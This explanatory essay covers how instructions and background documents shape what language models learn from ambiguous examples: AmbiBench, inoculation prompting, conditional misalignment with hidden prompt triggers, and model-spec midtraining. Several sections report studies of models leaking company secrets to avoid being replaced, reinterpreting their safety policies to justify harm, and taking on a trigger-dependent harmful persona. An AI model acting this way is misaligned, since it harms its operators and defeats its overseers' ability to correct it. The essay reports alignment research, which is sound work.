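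Words can also help without mentioning the category, by explaining why the sample looks the way it does. The learner that saw 50 positive photographs, all of tanks under cloud, assumed they were random members of the target concept and became almost certain that the concept was "tank and cloudy". Suppose a researcher then tells it that the photographers looked for positive examples only on cloudy days, because of their work schedule. Each photograph is now a random draw from the concept's cloudy members. Under both "tank" and "tank and cloudy", these members are of two kinds, tanks in the morning and tanks in the afternoon, so the photographs no longer favour either concept over the other. Under "cloudy" there are four kinds, because empty forest counts too. Each photograph is therefore twice as probable under "tank" as under "cloudy", and all 50 together favour "tank" over "cloudy" by 2⁵⁰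 to 1.

Once the schedule accounts for the clouds, the learner has no reason to treat clouds as part of the concept. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

### AmbiBench

These calculations assume a learner that understands the sentence and gives it the right weight. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues showed in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) that most language models at the time did not. Their test, AmbiBench, uses short sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labeled X or Y. The label depends on one of two features, for example whether the sentence mentions an animal or whether it mentions an outdoor place. Three such pairs of features make six tasks.

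In one experiment, people and models saw two sentences whose labels fitted either of two features, then had to label another. The instruction either named the feature that determined the label, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise", or replaced it with the words "category withheld". Without the name, people and the better models were right about half the time, as we would expect. However, people scored 100% without being told when the feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially salient to people, which would be an inductive bias that the models lacked.

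When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. The largest OpenAI models trained on human feedback came close. Equally large models without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it. Evidently, learning to predict human text was not enough to make a model use a plain instruction to choose between two rules.

Another experiment gave up to 20 examples. If the two features vary independently, the chance that *n* examples leave both possible is

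(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹,

or about 6% after five. The first example can't separate the features, because the learner doesn't yet know which letter stands for what, and each later one does so half the time. Naming the feature achieves the same thing before any example. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted, but every model fell well short of an ideal learner that is always right once the examples settle the question.

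Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci, a large model without human-feedback training, on only 272 ambiguous exercises from four of the tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. A copy fine-tuned on similar exercises with no ambiguity did not improve. All these models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that models can learn to work out which of several tasks someone means by practicing on ambiguous cases, and can then apply that skill to new ones.

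### Asking for the unwanted habit

Developers can also include an instruction with the examples during training and remove it when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses this to separate traits that always occur together in the data. The instruction asks for the trait the developers don't want.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever capitalised. A second test used half Spanish and half French answers. After ordinary training, the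 model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish instruction was added to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The examples fit both "answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". The original model already follows the second rule, so when the prompt includes the instruction, its predictions about the language are nearly right and training changes them little. Nothing in the prompt accounts for the capital letters, so the model learns to use them generally.

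The same method reduces the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on insecure code with the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions. A prompt about a model that writes code with subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by other researchers that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90% in training a production model.

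Riché and colleagues obtained a similar effect without words, which suggests that the model need not be accepting an excuse for its behaviour. They first trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They kept it attached while training a second adapter on the mixed data, then discarded it. Like the prompt, the first adapter supplied the trait during training, so the second had less need to learn it. The method even worked where no prompt could. A model trained on French answers that had been put into a cipher learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine set-ups, adapters gave somewhat better trade-offs than prompts on average, though the margins of error were wide. The effect apparently depends on something else producing the trait during training, and an instruction is one convenient way to arrange that.

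### What the prompt leaves open

Part of the benefit may come from changing the prompt at all. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven published set-ups and added prompts unrelated to either trait, such as a fact about Venus. In some set-ups these irrelevant prompts also suppressed the traits, because the model learned to show them only when the prompt was present. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Rewording the prompt thousands of ways restored the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. The results varied a good deal, and with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more. Most of the experiments used weaker models and a single training run, so they show that this effect exists but not how much of the earlier results it explains.

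A habit that depends on a prompt remains in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that would bring it out. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary answers. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question in the same format as the 90. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

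That last prompt means the opposite of the one used in training, but the training examples didn't rule it out as a trigger. Every answer in Hitler's style came with the same sentence, so the examples fit both "do this when asked for an unexpected character" and "do this when the prompt mentions unexpected characters". The instruction narrowed one version space but left another, about when the instruction applies. The outcome depended heavily on chance and on wording. With "be funny!", some of the models never named Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When a different inoculation prompt was used, only sentences very close to it were triggers.

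An innocent explanation can leave the same kind of gap. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on insecure code did not become broadly harmful when the user in each training example asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on the usual questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers.

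Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment, but the same change made little difference for Qwen3-32B. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training prompt 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own output, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. When it had learned from its own output, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered misaligned answers.

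Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute both failures, the leaks and the loss of the wanted trait, to a lack of contrast in the data. If every example has the same prompt, nothing shows the model how to behave without it. To supply that contrast, they find a few examples that show only the wanted trait and pair them with varied prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted trait. In tests on five pairs of traits, such examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. With these examples to show where the inoculation prompt applied, leakage fell to about the level of models that had never seen the unwanted trait. Mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm, but giving contaminated ones ordinary prompts quickly brought the leaks back.

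### Documents before the examples

Developers can supply an explanation even earlier. Some companies publish a "model spec" or "constitution", a document that sets out how their models should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on many synthetic texts about such a document, after its general training and before fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour.

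To test whether explanations affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples, researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable, accessible things, and another on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

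Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and has the chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The documents explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, quite unlike the test:

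| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many examples to reach a given result. This advantage can shrink with more examples. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero harmful actions without the documents, though by then the test was too easy to distinguish the methods.

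### When the examples point elsewhere

The cheese conversations never contradicted the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when a few examples do. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares out work by rules about qualifications and whose turn it is, or it can pick the cheapest crew to maximise profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where they led to different ones. In another version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite policy:

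| Policy in the documents | Examples | Test choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome almost completely, but a tiny share of contrary examples outweighed them. In the second row, "maximise profit" fits all 8,192 examples and "follow the charter" fits only 8,028, so a learner that relies on its examples should switch to maximising profit. The other 164 examples distinguish between the two goals, and all of them favour profit. The same effect would be useful if the documents were wrong, because a few examples could correct them.

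But developers' examples contain mistakes, so a developer who relies on documents to convey what the examples leave out needs the documents to keep their influence when a few examples are wrong. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Neither policy fit all the examples or had more support than the other, yet the documents' influence still weakened. This is better evidence that the documents act as a fairly weak prior.

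Asking the models about their policy would not have revealed the change. After training on the charter documents, the model with 2% contrary examples showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter in its answers as the model without them. Reinforcement learning also left a gap between what a model could state about the charter and what it did. With a different model and ambiguous tasks, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they let the model reason first, it often went through the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

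Another experiment tested rules that the examples never illustrated. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that relied on five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two, which had appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air adhered to these two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version given unrelated text instead of the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases for these clauses with general descriptions.

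In a second invented setting, a dialect of the Python programming language, fine-tuning undid some of what the model had learned from the documents. The largest model's use of the four rules that appeared in the examples rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four, which did not appear, fell from 75% to 50%. It often worked around those four, for example by writing out matrix multiplication instead of using the dialect's operator. One possible reason is that a thousand programs that never use a rule look like evidence against using it.

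Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. Documents about American culture might make a model more pro-American by themselves, so they checked whether documents and cheese conversations together did more than the sum of their separate effects. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the trait, the extra effect is

*T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither).

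Suppose 40% of a model's answers are pro-American with cheese alone or with neither cheese nor the documents, 55% with the documents alone and 70% with both. The extra effect is then 70 − 40 − 55 + 40 = 15 percentage points. Of the twelve effects, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American values but none for affordability. The original result therefore holds in some cases but depends on the model and the value.

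The results were more robust in the email agent test, where the documents protected against a few bad examples but not many. With documents and good examples, Qwen2.5-32B chose harmful actions 6% of the time. When the researchers reversed 2% of the examples, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When they reversed 20%, the rate was 67%, about where the model had started.

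Most of these results come from one training run each, and the invented settings are simple. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

### Do reasons carry further than rules?

A rule covers the cases it mentions, while the reason for it might help a model with cases nobody listed. But a reason may be too vague to restrain a model that has an incentive to misread it. Li and colleagues compared three documents with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed sub-rules of the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. In 20% of cases with the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm, compared with 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons.

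Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for older versions of Claude. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. According to Baines and colleagues, these effects can last through later reinforcement learning, and examples that explain why a response is right worked better than examples that only show it.

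Other findings are less encouraging. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the models later learned reasoning, and there were no clear gains in more realistic tests. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These reports are compatible, since training on reasons can generalize better than training on cases and still not generalize far enough. But they do mean that a written constitution is not a dependable substitute for examples of the situations that matter.

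### Words need interpreting too

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a more fundamental, philosophical objection than these measurements do. Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. The person's "plus" could mean addition, as we assume, or "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both, so those sums don't determine whether the person should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

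So far this resembles Goodman's "grue". Kripke adds that explanations do not help. If the person says that adding means putting two heaps together and counting the result, a sceptic can ask how they know that "count" doesn't have a similarly odd meaning for large heaps. People have also used any other words they might offer only a finite number of times. An instruction to an AI system would then be one more finite sample, and "the weather doesn't matter" would need interpreting as much as the photographs do.

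The objection shows that words can't settle a meaning by themselves, but they are rarely interpreted without other evidence of how people use them. Kripke, on behalf of Wittgenstein, answered that we count people as following a rule when their answers agree with their community's. A language model has trained on an enormous record of how a community uses its words, so it would take "plus" to mean addition for the same reason it would prefer "green" to "grue". Hibbard's appeal to human consensus was much less practical when he made it, because the systems he had in mind would have had to learn that consensus mostly from faces and voices.

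Experiments with invented words support this reply. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish about as well as a plain instruction did. A similar prompt, "You are Alice", which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents that used the token as the name of a "quarantine" mode, in which AI systems may behave badly for research purposes. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. Risky advice appeared in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for an ordinary model, and misbehaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. The same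 prompts made no difference without the documents.

The invented word had an effect partly because earlier text had given it a meaning, but even documents that gave it an unrelated meaning, "relate everything to baking", provided some protection. The model also did not treat the word quite as a person would. The prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which used the ordinary English word instead, brought the rate of risky advice back to 51%. In models trained by reinforcement learning, prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered bad behaviour. Inoculation prompting with ordinary words worked at least as well as the invented word in most comparisons.

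Where people agree on what an instruction means, their shared language is therefore enough to answer Kripke's sceptic. But training can still tie the model's behaviour to the instruction's wording instead of its meaning.
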